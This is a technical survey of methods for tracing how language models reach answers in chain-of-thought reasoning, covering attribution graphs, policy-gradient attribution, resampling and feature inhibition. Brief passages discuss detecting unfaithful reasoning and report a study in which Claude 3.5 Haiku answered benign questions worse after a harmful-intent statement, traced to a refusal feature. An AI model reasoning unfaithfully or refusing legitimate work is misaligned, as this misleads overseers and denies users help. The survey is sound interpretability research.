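The transcoders have about 34 billion parameters in total, more than four times as many as Llama 3.1 8B, because each of the 32 layers needs two matrices of 131,072 by 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per parameter, they take up 69 gigabytes. Training used 10 billion tokens of text and 32 high-end graphics processors (GPUs). Others can download the transcoders from Hugging Face's *TopK Transcoder Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct* page, but would need to train new ones for any other model. Extra training on chat data didn't consistently improve CRV.

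Building the graphs also takes time. Hanna and Ameisen needed from seconds per graph for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion. At half a minute each, graphs for all 290,000 labelled steps would take about 100 days on one GPU.

CRV runs out of memory sooner on longer text. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used the published transcoders to detect reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. CRV ran out of memory on two of the paper's four datasets when run on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

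Their own method, CIE-Scorer, traces only selected tokens in each sentence. It first drops the tokens the model was most certain of. For each remaining token, it substitutes another, lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the sentence and the predictions after it change. It keeps the tokens with the largest effects and builds the sentence's graph at the last of them. This cut the number of traced tokens by 62% to 69% and peak memory by about half.

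CIE-Scorer then compares these graphs with the model's ordinary internal activity on the same sentences, on the theory that the two should match when the reasoning is faithful. It identified unfaithful traces with 78% accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 77% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. CRV reached 68% and 63%, though the comparison is a little unfair because CRV was designed to detect wrong steps, not unfaithful ones. Transfer was again weak for mathematics, and most scores fell to less than half when training or testing involved AQuA.

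The rewriting step in CIE-Scorer is a small form of resampling that briefly explores what else the model could have written, but CIE-Scorer uses the result only to choose tokens. To arrange the sentences of a trace into a larger graph, it links each one to the next and to others with similar internal representations, but these links don't measure whether one sentence caused another.

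## Taking gradients through sampling: the policy-gradient proposal

CRV and CIE-Scorer build their graphs from gradients, and a gradient can't pass through a sampled token. In a forum post that followed his November 2025 blog posts on policy gradients, interpretability researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso proposed taking the gradient of an average over many rollouts instead, as policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning do. The method uses these gradients to find the parts of a trained network that influence where a chain of thought ends up.

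Garriga-Alonso hadn't implemented the method when he posted it. His formula leaves out part of the gradient, but that part is easy to restore. Noise is a harder problem, and it gets worse as traces get longer.

### A switch for every component

The proposal extends circuit discovery, the search for the part of a network that is responsible for a behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, including Garriga-Alonso, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, then use activation patching to find the components involved. They run the model on a clean input but replace one component's activity with its activity on a corrupted input. For example, the clean prompt might mention Dallas and the corrupted one Oakland. If patching a component changes the answer from "Austin" to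 "Sacramento", that component carries information about the city or its state.

Patching components one at a time takes a forward pass for each. A faster approach gives every component j a switch z_j:

activity of j = z_j × (clean activity) + (1 − z_j) × (corrupted activity).

The component works normally at z_j = 1 and is fully patched at z_j = 0. The derivative of the metric with respect to z_j estimates the effect of patching, and one backward pass gives this derivative for every component. The method is called edge attribution patching when the components are edges between parts of the network. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), edge attribution patching needs a small, constant number of forward and backward passes instead of one forward pass per edge.

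*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that the estimate fails when the derivative is near zero at the clean activity. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as a component's switch z goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 0.9. The derivative at z = 1 is zero, even though turning the component off would lower the probability by 0.8. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the derivative from z = 0 to z = 1, which gives 0.8 here. If all the switches move together, the components' scores add up to the total change in the metric.

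The standard combination of the two methods moves the input embeddings gradually from corrupted to clean, often in only five steps. Garriga-Alonso instead moves all the switches together. Both versions work within one forward pass or on a fixed text, but neither accounts for how moving a switch changes the text the model samples.

### From a single draw to an average

Let p_z(x) be the probability that the model writes the text x when its switches are set to z, and let F(x) be a score for that text, such as 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. The average score is

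J(z) = Σ p_z(x) × F(x),

where the sum runs over every possible text. The score of a given text doesn't depend on the switches, so they affect J only through the probabilities, which change smoothly. The sum has far too many terms to compute, but the derivative of a logarithm gives a way to estimate its gradient from samples. Since ∇log p = ∇p / p, we can write ∇p as p × ∇log p, and therefore

∇J(z) = Σ p_z(x) × F(x) × ∇log p_z(x) = E[F(x) × ∇log p_z(x)].

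This is the score-function identity, where E is the average over texts sampled from the model. To use it, one samples traces, scores them with F, multiplies each score by the gradient of that trace's log probability, and averages the results. This doesn't require differentiating F, so F can be a check of the answer or a grade from another model.

The log probability of a trace is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so its gradient is a sum of ordinary gradients, one per token, each computed on fixed text. The score weights that sum by the trace's outcome. Unlike a stack of separate token graphs, this gives a feature that promotes "Texas" credit for "Austin" if traces containing "Texas" end in "Austin" more often than other traces do.

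In the Texas and Austin example, if q is the probability of "Texas", the probability of "Austin" is

0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.9q,

so its derivative with respect to q is 0.9. The score-function route gives the same number. The derivative of the log probability is 1/q if the model writes "Texas" and −1/(1 − q) if it writes something else. At q = 0.9 the average is

0.9 × 0.95 × (1/0.9) − 0.1 × 0.05 × (1/0.1) = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

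The feature raises q from 0.4 to 0.9. If q rises linearly as the feature's switch goes from 0 to 1, the derivative with respect to the switch is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. This is the feature's total effect, while attribution on the fixed text gives zero.

### The part the formula leaves out

Garriga-Alonso doesn't use a score that depends only on the text. His loss, D, compares the output of the full network with the output of the switched network, on text sampled from the switched network. The switches therefore affect both the text and the loss on any given text. By the product rule,

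∇E[D_z(x)] = E[D_z(x) × ∇log p_z(x)] + E[∇D_z(x)].

The expression with the logarithm is the sampling term, which accounts for influence through the sampled tokens. E[∇D_z(x)] is the fixed-text term, the average of what ordinary attribution measures on each text. The post includes only the sampling term. Its formula comes from reinforcement learning, where the loss doesn't depend directly on the quantity being varied. The post mentions this condition, but the loss it defines does depend directly on that quantity.

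The variant of the example in which later positions also read the feature through attention shows what this costs. There the probability of "Austin" after "Texas" is 0.95 with the feature and 0.85 without it. If this probability also rises in a straight line with the switch, averaging over the switch's range gives

sampling term = 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.425

fixed-text term = 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.065,

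where 0.90 and 0.65 are the average probabilities of "Austin" after "Texas" and of "Texas" itself. Together they make 0.49, the total effect worked out earlier. The post's formula would give 0.425.

That loss is fairly small, but it could be much larger. If a component acts only in the last forward pass, after the model has written its chain of thought, it has no effect on the sampled text. The post's formula would give the component no credit, even if it determines the answer.

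One easy repair is to differentiate D as well, which the same backward pass can do. The other is to sample the answer along with the reasoning and score only the finished text. D then no longer depends directly on the switches, and the sampling term contains the whole effect.

Corrupting the text is a harder problem because, after each sampled token, the method needs a corrupted version of that token to compute the next step. "Oakland" can replace "Dallas", but "Wait" or a line of algebra has no obvious replacement. *Beyond Patching* similarly argues that pairs of original and corrupted text are much harder to construct for natural or multi-step behaviour than for templated prompts. One could instead set the component to zero or to its average activity, but either can put the network in a state it never reaches by itself.

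### How noisy the estimate is

In the original example, where the true derivative with respect to q is 0.9, a single sampled trace gives an estimate of 0.95/0.9 = 1.06 if it contains "Texas" and −0.05/0.1 = −0.5 if it doesn't. The variance is

0.9 × 0.1 × (1.06 + 0.5)² = 0.22,

for a standard deviation of 0.47. With 100 traces, the standard error is under 0.05, which is good enough.

The usual way to reduce the noise is to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from the score. This doesn't change the expected result, because probabilities sum to one, so ∇log p averages to zero. If "Texas" had a probability of 0.5, the two possible estimates would be 1.9 and −0.1. Subtracting the average score of 0.5 makes both estimates 0.9, which removes the noise.

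At q = 0.9, however, the average score is 0.86, and subtracting it makes the estimates 0.1 and 8.1. The standard deviation rises to 2.4, five times its value without a baseline. The best baseline here is 0.14, which again makes both estimates 0.9. The average is a bad choice because the rare alternative to "Texas" has both a very large gradient and a very different score. In a long trace, usually no single token dominates like this, and the average works well.

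Length is a bigger problem, because the variance of the estimate grows roughly in proportion to the length of the trace. The gradient of the log probability has one term per token, and these terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. The table shows how many rollouts it would take to get a standard error of 0.1 if each token's term has a standard deviation of 0.1 (an invented figure), 86% of traces are right, and a trace scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The calculation treats the score as unrelated to the size of the terms.

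| Length of trace | Without a baseline | With the average as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 86 | 12 |
| 5,000 tokens | 4,300 | 600 |

One could also measure the effect by finite differences, resampling with the component on and then off. If the share of correct answers falls from 86% to 41%, about 36 rollouts in each condition give the same standard error, whatever the length of the trace. But those 72 rollouts measure only one component. Since the gradient's 600 rollouts measure every component, with these numbers it needs fewer rollouts once there are more than about eight components to test.

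Even if none of a million features had any effect, about seven would score beyond ±0.45 by chance at this level of noise. It therefore makes sense to use the gradient to shortlist features and then test those features by switching them off.

### The objection from chaos

A commenter found the proposal fairly persuasive but worried about butterfly effects. In long chains of thought, a tiny change in one component might alter an early word and completely change what follows. A gradient, which describes the effect of tiny changes, might then be a poor guide to what the component does.

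Garriga-Alonso replied that if the system is truly chaotic, there is no good way to estimate the average outcome. This seems too pessimistic, because with 100 rollouts the standard error of the share of right answers is at most five percentage points, however chaotic the model is. Chaos could still make the gradient useless if the average changes so abruptly between two switch settings that a few sampled slopes miss most of the change.

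His better reply is that the true effects of neurons may not be very chaotic even if the gradient estimates are. He notes that policy gradients have proved much less chaotic than the reparameterization trick, which fixes the random noise in advance and differentiates through the whole run. The trick requires continuous steps, so it wouldn't work for sampled tokens anyway. He also suggests that finite differences might have less variance, which agrees with the comparison above for a single component.

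None of this had been tested at the time, partly because of software limits. vLLM, a popular library for fast text generation, can't mix clean and corrupted activity the way the method requires, and the Hugging Face library was too slow on long texts.

### Integrated Policy Gradient

*From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has since applied a similar method, called Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG). It scores neurons in the residual stream, or features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from it. The switches go from zero activity to normal activity in ten steps, so the method needs no corrupted text. The score of a trace is either a check of the final answer or a reward model's rating. Both depend only on the text, so the fixed-text term is zero, and omitting it, as the proposal does, causes no error here.

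Li and colleagues use the average score of a group of only three or five rollouts on the same question as a baseline. They subtract it from each rollout's score, then divide by the group's standard deviation. If each answer were right 82% of the time, all the rollouts in a group of three would get the same score in 56% of cases, and the group would contribute nothing. A reward model avoids this by giving graded scores. That may be one reason reward-model scores did better than simple answer checks on three of four benchmarks and tied on the other.

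IPG finds components that matter for solving math problems. Setting the top-ranked features of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to zero lowered its accuracy on 500 competition problems from 63% to 29%, while zeroing random features lowered it only to 60%. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, zeroing the same features did no more harm than zeroing random ones. Amplifying the top-ranked features raised accuracy on the competition problems only slightly, to 66%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, it raised the number of correct answers from three to six, but amplifying random components gave five.

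The most relevant test compares IPG with actual resampling. Li and colleagues switched off random groups of neurons while the model generated its answers, and noted which groups reduced accuracy most when switched off. They then checked how many neurons in these groups were in each method's top 5%.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math (about 550 tokens) | DeepSeek distilled model (about 4,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
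| Random choice | 6% | 6% |
| Integrated gradients on fixed text | 9% | 7% |
| IPG | 31% | 25% |

On the longer traces, integrated gradients on fixed text did hardly better than chance, while IPG found about four times as many of the neurons on the reference list as a random choice would. IPG's overlap with that list fell only a little when the traces were seven times as long, which is some evidence against the worry about chaos. About three quarters of the neurons on the two lists differ, but part of the mismatch may come from the reference list. It was built by testing random groups of many neurons, so an unimportant neuron can be included just because it was grouped with important ones.

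The method also departs from its derivation. Integrating correctly requires sampling new traces at every switch setting, because the model writes different texts at each. Li and colleagues do this in their proof, but their formula for computing scores uses traces from the unmodified model and recomputes only the probabilities. In the Texas and Austin example, this gives 0.68 without a baseline and 0.21 with the average score as baseline, when the right answer is 0.45. A baseline is harmless only when the traces come from the same model whose probabilities we differentiate. These errors may not change the ranking of components, but contrary to the paper's claim, the scores no longer add up to the change in accuracy.

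As written, the formula also counts only the effect of activity at each position on the token sampled there. It omits that activity's effect on later tokens through attention, which an attribution graph includes. And it sums each component's scores over the whole trace, so it produces a ranked list of components with no edges between them. Garriga-Alonso's version would allow separate switches for edges and for individual time steps, which could show where in a trace a component matters.

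The evidence that averaging over switch settings helps is weak. Neurons selected with IPG led to only six more correct answers on the 500 competition problems than neurons selected with a plain policy gradient, and one more on the AIME. Li and colleagues also report that the scores become reliable with at least 20 questions, but amplifying the chosen components gave 83.2% accuracy on grade-school problems with either 10 or 20 questions, and 83.6% with 500. These differences are too small to show much about how noisy the scores are.

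### Replaying a run with the same noise

The policy gradient averages over the sampler's randomness, whereas the replays of Chatzi and colleagues hold it fixed. Their Gumbel rule builds on a causal model from *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). In one of their examples, a model writes "A" when "A" has probability 0.6 and the alternative has 0.4. If a change to the text shifts these to 0.7 and 0.3, the replay is certain to produce "A" again.

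*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) applies this to changes inside the model. Given a sentence, the algorithm infers noise values that could have produced it, then reuses them to generate the sentence again with the altered model. A researcher could therefore remove a feature and see what the model would have written in a particular reasoning trace without it.

The answer depends on the noise rule. If we take the runs that contain "Texas" with the feature on and replay them without it, 44% (40 of 90) still contain "Texas", compared with 40% of fresh samples without the feature. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) criticizes the general tendency of token-level replays to favour the observed token. Some of this tendency is reasonable when the question is about one particular run. But the rule preserves words rather than meanings, so it can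 keep a word even where the changed context gives it a different role.

Fixed noise can also make finite differences more precise, because identical noise cancels out. In the example, a standard error of 0.1 requires about 25 pairs of runs with and without the feature, compared with 36 independent runs in each condition. The advantage is far larger for weak features. If a feature raised the probability of "Texas" only from 0.89 to 0.90, 99% of the pairs would be identical, and the variance would be about 28 times smaller than with independent runs.

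Much of this advantage may disappear in a long trace. Once the two runs differ by a word, the same noise applies to different sentences, and the runs gradually become no more alike than two independent samples. Replaying also tests one intervention at a time, so it can't search through a million features as a gradient can. It would be more useful for checking a short list of features, starting from a point in the trace where the outcome is still uncertain.

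## Combining the levels: from an important sentence to a feature graph

Resampling finds the sentences that change an answer, but it doesn't show what in the model produced them. An attribution graph shows some of that, but only for a token that the researcher has to pick. The obvious plan is to use resampling to pick the token. A full procedure along these lines has five steps:

1. Find an important sentence by resampling. *Thought Anchors* and several later projects have done this.
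2. Find the token in that sentence where the outcomes diverge. Researchers have done this too, mostly on fairly short texts.
3. Build an attribution graph for the difference between that token and its main rival. Public software can do it, but nobody seems to have published such a graph for a token found by resampling a reasoning trace.
4. Where the graph ends at a token the model wrote, build that token's graph as well. One project does this automatically, but doesn't measure how much influence passes from one graph to the next.
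5. Inhibit the suspected feature and let the model write the rest many times. The Claude 3.5 Haiku studies did this for short responses. Li and colleagues did it for whole sets of mathematics problems, though not to test a path from a graph.

No study seems to have run all five steps on one trace, so the procedure as a whole is still a proposal.

### From a sentence to one word

An invented example can illustrate all five steps. A user writes, "A jacket is on sale for $80, which is 20% off. What did it cost originally?" The answer is $100, but a careless solver adds 20% to $80 and gets $96. In its trace, the model writes, "The $80 is the price after the discount. So I need to divide 80 by 0.8." It ends with $100.

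For step 1, the model writes 100 rollouts from just before the second of these sentences, and 67 end in the correct answer, $100. In 60 rollouts the new sentence again proposes dividing, and 57 of these are correct. In the other 40 it means something else, and only 10 (25%) are correct. With the original sentence in place, 95% of rollouts are correct. Counterfactual importance compares the 25% with the 95%, which gives a score of 1.70, the highest in the trace.

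The technique for step 2 comes from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), by Eric Bigelow, Ari Holtzman and others. It starts from one finished text and notes the likely alternatives at each token. For each alternative w, it puts w in the text and samples the rest many times, which gives a distribution of outcomes, o(w). The distribution at that position is then the average

o = Σ p(w) × o(w),

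where p(w) is the probability of w. A forking token is one whose replacement leads to a very different outcome. In the invented trace, the fork comes after "So I need to":

| Next word | Probability | Rollouts that end in $100 |
|---|---|---|
| divide | 0.6 | 95% |
| add | 0.3 | 15% |
| any other | 0.1 | 55% |

The average is 67%. The share of right answers stays there through "So I need to" and jumps to 95% at "divide".

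The best rival for step 3 is the word with the largest product of its probability and the difference it makes to the answer, which isn't always the second most likely word. If "calculate" were as likely as "add" but led to the same answer as "divide", a graph comparing "divide" with "calculate" would explain only a choice of wording. "Add" accounts for 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.15), or 24 of the 28 percentage points between 67% and 95%.

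Starting with sentences saves a lot of compute. For an average trace from *Thought Anchors*, 100 rollouts from every token would generate about 880 million tokens, compared with 30 million for 100 from every sentence. Resampling every token of one 29-token sentence halfway through the trace would add only about 6 million.

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to further reduce the compute needed. They generated 1.77 billion tokens on 100 multiple-choice questions, resampling Llama-3-8B-Instruct from every token and R1-Distill-Llama-8B from every sentence. With 20 rollouts per position, the share of each answer jumps up and down from one position to the next. Most of these jumps are sampling noise, since they disappear with hundreds of rollouts, leaving a smooth curve with a few sharp forks.

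Neighbouring positions between forks therefore carry nearly the same information. Bigelow and colleagues use a statistical test to find the forks, then pool the rollouts between them. For the reasoning model, 5 rollouts per sentence with pooling were about as accurate as 25 without it, and 30 were about as accurate as 93. The gain almost disappeared at 100 rollouts.

Pooling is less useful at the forks, which step 2 has to find. For the largest forks, the pooled estimate was slightly worse than the raw data. Skipping positions is riskier still. With 30 rollouts per position, the error near forks rose from 0.07 when the researchers resampled every fourth token to 0.16 when they resampled every sixteenth, which effectively missed the fork. The error is the distance between the estimated distribution of answers and the one measured with 200 rollouts at every token, from 0 if they are identical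 to 1 if they don't overlap. So it seems sensible to pool in step 1 and use plain counts at every token in step 2. The continuations in these tests were at most 1,536 tokens long, so it's unclear how well the method works on longer traces.

### Predicting importance with probes

Once trained, a probe scores every sentence from the model's internal activity, so step 1 would need no new rollouts. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* also argues that if a probe can read a sentence's importance from this activity, then importance scores probably reflect something real in the computation and aren't just a product of how researchers measure them.

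This is only partly convincing, because a probe might do well just by recognizing planning sentences or sentences near the start of a trace. That wouldn't show that the model represents how much depends on a sentence. Comparing sentences of the same type at similar positions would be a good check.

Probes also don't help with step 2. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, the design that usually worked best keeps the layers separate but averages the activity over all the tokens of a reasoning step. Such a probe could flag "So I need to divide 80 by 0.8" but couldn't single out "divide". The paper also tests small transformers that read the activity without averaging it, but these did worse and took much more compute to train.

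### A graph for "divide" rather than "add"

An ordinary attribution graph for "divide" would contain many features that don't affect the choice between "divide" and "add". For example, a feature that predicts an arithmetic verb might raise the logit of "divide" (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities) by 4. The feature would look important, but if it also raises the logit of "add" by 4, it doesn't favour either word.

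The circuit-tracer library can build a graph for the difference between two logits instead. Each feature s then has an edge of

a_s × [w(s→divide) − w(s→add)],

where a_s is the feature's activity. The arithmetic-verb feature gets an edge of zero. Suppose a second feature, for reduced prices, adds 1.2 to the logit of "divide" and takes 0.4 off the logit of "add". Its edge is 1.6. The two words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, so their logits differ by ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69, and everything else in the graph must add up to −0.91. Some of that might come from features that connect "20% off" with adding 20% back.

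This partly answers a question in the 2025 review by Lindsey and colleagues. They note that a graph explains why a model did one thing but not why it didn't do another, and ask how to find the edges that suppressed the alternative. The reduced-price feature lowers "add" by 0.4, which counts in the difference graph as much as raising "divide" by 0.4.

We can also use the edge to predict what removing the feature would do. If the feature's two contributions disappeared and nothing else changed, the probability of "divide" would fall to 0.25 and that of "add" would rise to 0.61. Based on the table above, the share of right answers would fall from 67% to 40%.

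One could also build a graph for the outcome itself, since Hanna and colleagues designed the library to accept any function of the logits. The function should weight each word's logit by p(w) × (o(w) − o), where o(w) is now the share of right answers after that word and o is the average. This weight is the rate at which the average outcome changes with the logit. It is 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.67) = 0.168 for "divide", −0.156 for "add", and −0.012 for the other words together. The reduced-price feature then has an edge of 0.168 × 1.2 + 0.156 × 0.4 = 0.26, close to the 27-point change from removing the feature outright. This version doesn't require choosing a rival word, and the rollouts from step 2 already supply the weights. The experiment would be easy, but there seems to be no published example.

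### Explaining why the model read a particular word

Suppose that the reduced-price feature gets most of its input from the word "after" in the previous sentence. To find out why the model attended to that word, a researcher could use the feature pairs of Kamath and colleagues. For each attention head,

attention score = Σ a_i × a_j × m_ij + bias and error terms,

where i runs over the features at the position that reads, j runs over those at the position it reads from, and m_ij measures how well the head matches the two. In the jacket trace, a large term might pair a feature for choosing an operation with a feature for the status of a price.

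They also split each edge of the graph by attention head, so a researcher knows which heads' scores to examine. To make this possible, they draw edges only between adjacent layers, because the number of routes through different heads grows exponentially over longer distances.

In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose the year World War II ended from three options. The original graph led from the label "B" straight to the answer "B", which did not explain why the model chose it. The pairs of features showed that the relevant heads attend to a feature that marks correct answers, and that this feature was active on the option "1945". The researchers confirmed this by suppressing the feature on that option and adding it to the wrong ones.

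A pair of features explains the score of one word, but how much a head attends to that word also depends on the scores of the other words in the text. A head may attend to "after" because "after" has a high score or because something lowered the scores of other words. Kamath and colleagues can also compute the negative terms, which lower scores, but they have to look for the important ones by hand. That works for a short question but would be difficult in a trace with thousands of tokens.

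### Joining two graphs at "after"

The model wrote "after" itself, so the path ends there at a root node. Step 4 is to build a graph for "after". The alternative is "before", which would have made $80 the original price. "After" had a probability of 0.8 and "before" 0.2, so their logits differ by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Suppose the new graph traces this whole difference to a feature for sales, which is active on the user's words "on sale for", and the other contributions cancel out.

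If the sales feature contributes 1.39 to "after", and the embedding of "after" contributes 1.2 to the choice of "divide", the product of these two edges, 1.67, doesn't measure anything. The graph for "after" ends in logits, while the graph for "divide" starts from the embedding of a word that is already in the text. A higher logit makes "after" more likely to appear, but its embedding is the same whether the word had a probability of 0.8 or 0.01.

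The edge from the embedding also measures the contribution of "after" against the wrong baseline, an embedding of zero, which no text contains. The real alternative is a text with "before" in the same place, and "before" would make contributions of its own.

The correct conversion goes through probabilities:

effect through the word = Σ [p(w) with the feature − p(w) without it] × o(w),

where w runs over the words the model could have written, and o(w) is again the share of right answers that follow. The changes in probability add up to zero, so a word only matters if it leads to a different outcome from its rivals.

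The graph for "after" supplies the changes in probability. Without the sales feature, the two logits are equal and each word has a probability of 0.5. Rollouts supply the outcomes. After "before", the model writes "divide" only 20% of the time and "add" 70% of the time, so 35% of its answers are right, compared with 67% after "after". The effect is therefore

(0.8 − 0.5) × 0.67 + (0.2 − 0.5) × 0.35 = 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.096,

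or about 10 percentage points.

We can get the same number by multiplying along the chain, as long as the factors are differences in probability:

0.3 × (0.6 − 0.2) × (0.95 − 0.15) = 0.096.

The three factors are the feature's effect on "after", the effect of "after" on "divide", and the effect of "divide" on the answer. Their product is exact here because the earlier word affects the answer only by shifting probability between "divide" and "add". In a real trace, "after" could also influence the answer in other ways, so the rollouts that follow each word are more reliable than the product.

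Even a strong edge has little effect on the probability of a word that the model was almost certain to write. If "after" had a probability of 0.99, removing a contribution of 1.39 would lower it only to 0.96, a tenth of the effect in the example. The effect also depends on the sampling temperature. These calculations assume a temperature of 1, but *Thought Anchors* used 0.6. The sampler then divides every logit by 0.6, so one has to divide the edges by 0.6 before converting them to changes in probability.

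### GraphGhost

GraphGhost (Dai, Long and colleagues, 2025) already automates the tracing in step 4. It starts from the final answer token and builds that token's attribution graph. It then does the same for every generated token in that graph, and continues back until only the tokens of the question remain. It merges these graphs into one for the whole response.

In one example, Qwen3-0.6B answers a word problem with 14. The merged graph shows the model copying 30 and 28 from the question and numbering its steps in order. It also links the "1" in "14" to the equals sign just before it. The researchers also traced larger models, including two that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Tracing each response took between half an hour and three hours on one high-end GPU.

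The merged graph has no weights. It records only whether one token contributed to another, so a link that changes a probability by 10 percentage points looks the same as one that has no effect. Dai and colleagues keep the weights only when combining graphs from many responses, and even then they add up contributions to logits without converting them into probabilities. The graphs contain useful information, since interventions on well-connected nodes changed the model's reasoning. But a researcher couldn't use a graph to predict how much an intervention would change the answer.

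A merged graph can also grow until it includes most of the trace. If every token's graph keeps five earlier tokens and they don't overlap, the fourth round of tracing reaches 625 tokens. The conversion above suggests limiting this by following a path only while its estimated effect on the answer is above some minimum, such as two percentage points. Words that the model was practically certain to write would drop out immediately. This would need rollouts at each remaining generated token, so there would have to be few of them.

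### Inhibiting the feature

For step 5, the model writes the jacket trace again from just before "after", 400 times in each of three conditions. The results, also invented, might look like this:

| Sales feature | Writes "after" | Answers $100 |
|---|---|---|
| left alone | 80% | 61% |
| inhibited for this word only | 50% | 51% |
| inhibited for the rest of the trace | 50% | 41% |

The drop from 61% to 51% matches the prediction from the graphs. With 400 rollouts per condition, the drop has a standard error of 3.5 points, which makes it fairly clear evidence. With 100 rollouts, it would be in doubt. When the researcher inhibits the feature throughout, the share falls by another 10 points. This part of the influence must reach the answer by other routes, such as later positions attending directly to "on sale for". If the second condition had given 60%, the path through "after" would have been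 wrong, even if its features looked sensible.

circuit-tracer can hold a feature at a chosen level while the model generates text. In the demonstration by Hanna and colleagues, Gemma-2 (2B) continues a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan. Normally it carries on in Spanish, but when they set its features for Spanish to −2 times their usual activity, it continued in English. They show only one continuation for each condition, which is enough for a change of language but not for a shift of 10 points. A proper test should also inhibit other features that are equally active, in case any disturbance of that size lowers accuracy.

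### Reasoning models with open transcoders

Steps 3 and 4 need transcoders for the model that generated the trace. Most of the models that researchers have resampled don't have any on circuit-tracer's list, including R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the main model in *Thought Anchors*. The list does cover the dense Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which can generate a long chain of thought before they answer. The other models on it, Gemma-2 (2B) and two Llama models with 1 billion parameters, aren't reasoning models.

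The transcoders that Zhao and colleagues trained for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct might partly work for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, since both come from the same base model. But training on reasoning traces changed R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so the transcoders' reconstruction errors would probably be larger.

Starting with the Qwen3 models would be easier. Du and colleagues found consequential steps in traces from Qwen3-1.7B, and Macar and colleagues resampled Qwen3-8B's decisions about job applicants. Both models have open transcoders, so someone could take a few of the steps that Du and colleagues identified and go straight to step 2. For short prompts, building the graphs would need a GPU with at most about 40 gigabytes of memory, so the trace would have to be short or the user would have to cap the number of nodes.

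### Where the procedure could fail

The procedure assumes that a trace has a few decisive points, and many traces don't. Du and colleagues found few consequential steps, and the effect of a hint can build up gradually. *Forking Fast* resampled 100 questions, but its analysis of forks with a jump of at least 0.20 covers only 21. If twenty sentences each shift the answer by three points, one would need twenty pairs of graphs, and no single pair would explain much. The policy-gradient method suits such traces better because it adds up small effects over the whole text.

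Error nodes are the second problem. The 2025 review reports that in many cases they block the important circuits, and joining graphs makes this worse. In the short prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, 61% of the influence could be traced back to the input tokens with cross-layer features, and 37% with single-layer ones. If every graph in a chain did as well, a chain of two would trace 37% with cross-layer features and 14% with single-layer ones, and a chain of three would trace 23% and 5%. The open Qwen-3 transcoders are single-layer. These figures are rough, because a researcher follows one particular path, not the average, but they suggest that chains of more than two or three graphs won't work with current transcoders.

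The details of the features may also be misleading because, according to the review, transcoders can split up structures that the model represents as a whole. For example, other research suggests that language models represent numbers on something like a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition show a large table of separate features for particular combinations of numbers.

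### Whether the detail is worth it

Feature graphs take relatively little compute. A graph of a short text takes a minute or two, while for an average trace, step 1 takes about 30 million tokens, step 2 about 6 million and step 5 about 2.5 million. The larger requirements are training the transcoders, which someone has to do once for each model, and the hour or more that a person needs to understand a graph.

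Researchers can often run a simpler test without features. In the jacket example, they could change "on sale for $80" to "priced at $80" and resample to see whether the word "sale" matters. The argument for features is that this test requires someone to suspect the word "sale" first, which is easy here but could be very hard in a trace where the cause is unexpected. The 2025 review makes this argument for what it calls unsupervised methods, which let researchers look at a mechanism before they have a hypothesis about it, but it lists as an open question which applications need this much detail.

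The best evidence in favour comes from short questions. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions. It answered all of them correctly, but accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a statement that the user intended harm. By examining pairs of features, they found that harm-detecting features at the position attention heads read from combined with a refusal feature at the position they read into, which lowered attention to the correct answer. Inhibiting that one refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Resampling would have shown that the harmful statement mattered, but it couldn't have found the feature. The finding also applies to a whole set of questions, not just one text. The researchers describe it as preliminary, and each answer was a single letter, so no influence passed through generated text.

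Two of the leading interpretability teams have nevertheless moved away from this kind of detail. Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems they can solve directly, with measurable progress, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Nanda and two of his co-authors also worked on *Thought Anchors* or *Thought Branches*, which don't use features. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

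Some of Lindsey's reasons support parts of the combined procedure. The team increasingly investigates incidents of model misbehavior, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" and which parts of the context influenced it. Steps 3 and 4 address both questions. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If more of the reasoning happens inside the model, internal methods become more important, but step 1 becomes less useful because fewer of the causes are sentences.

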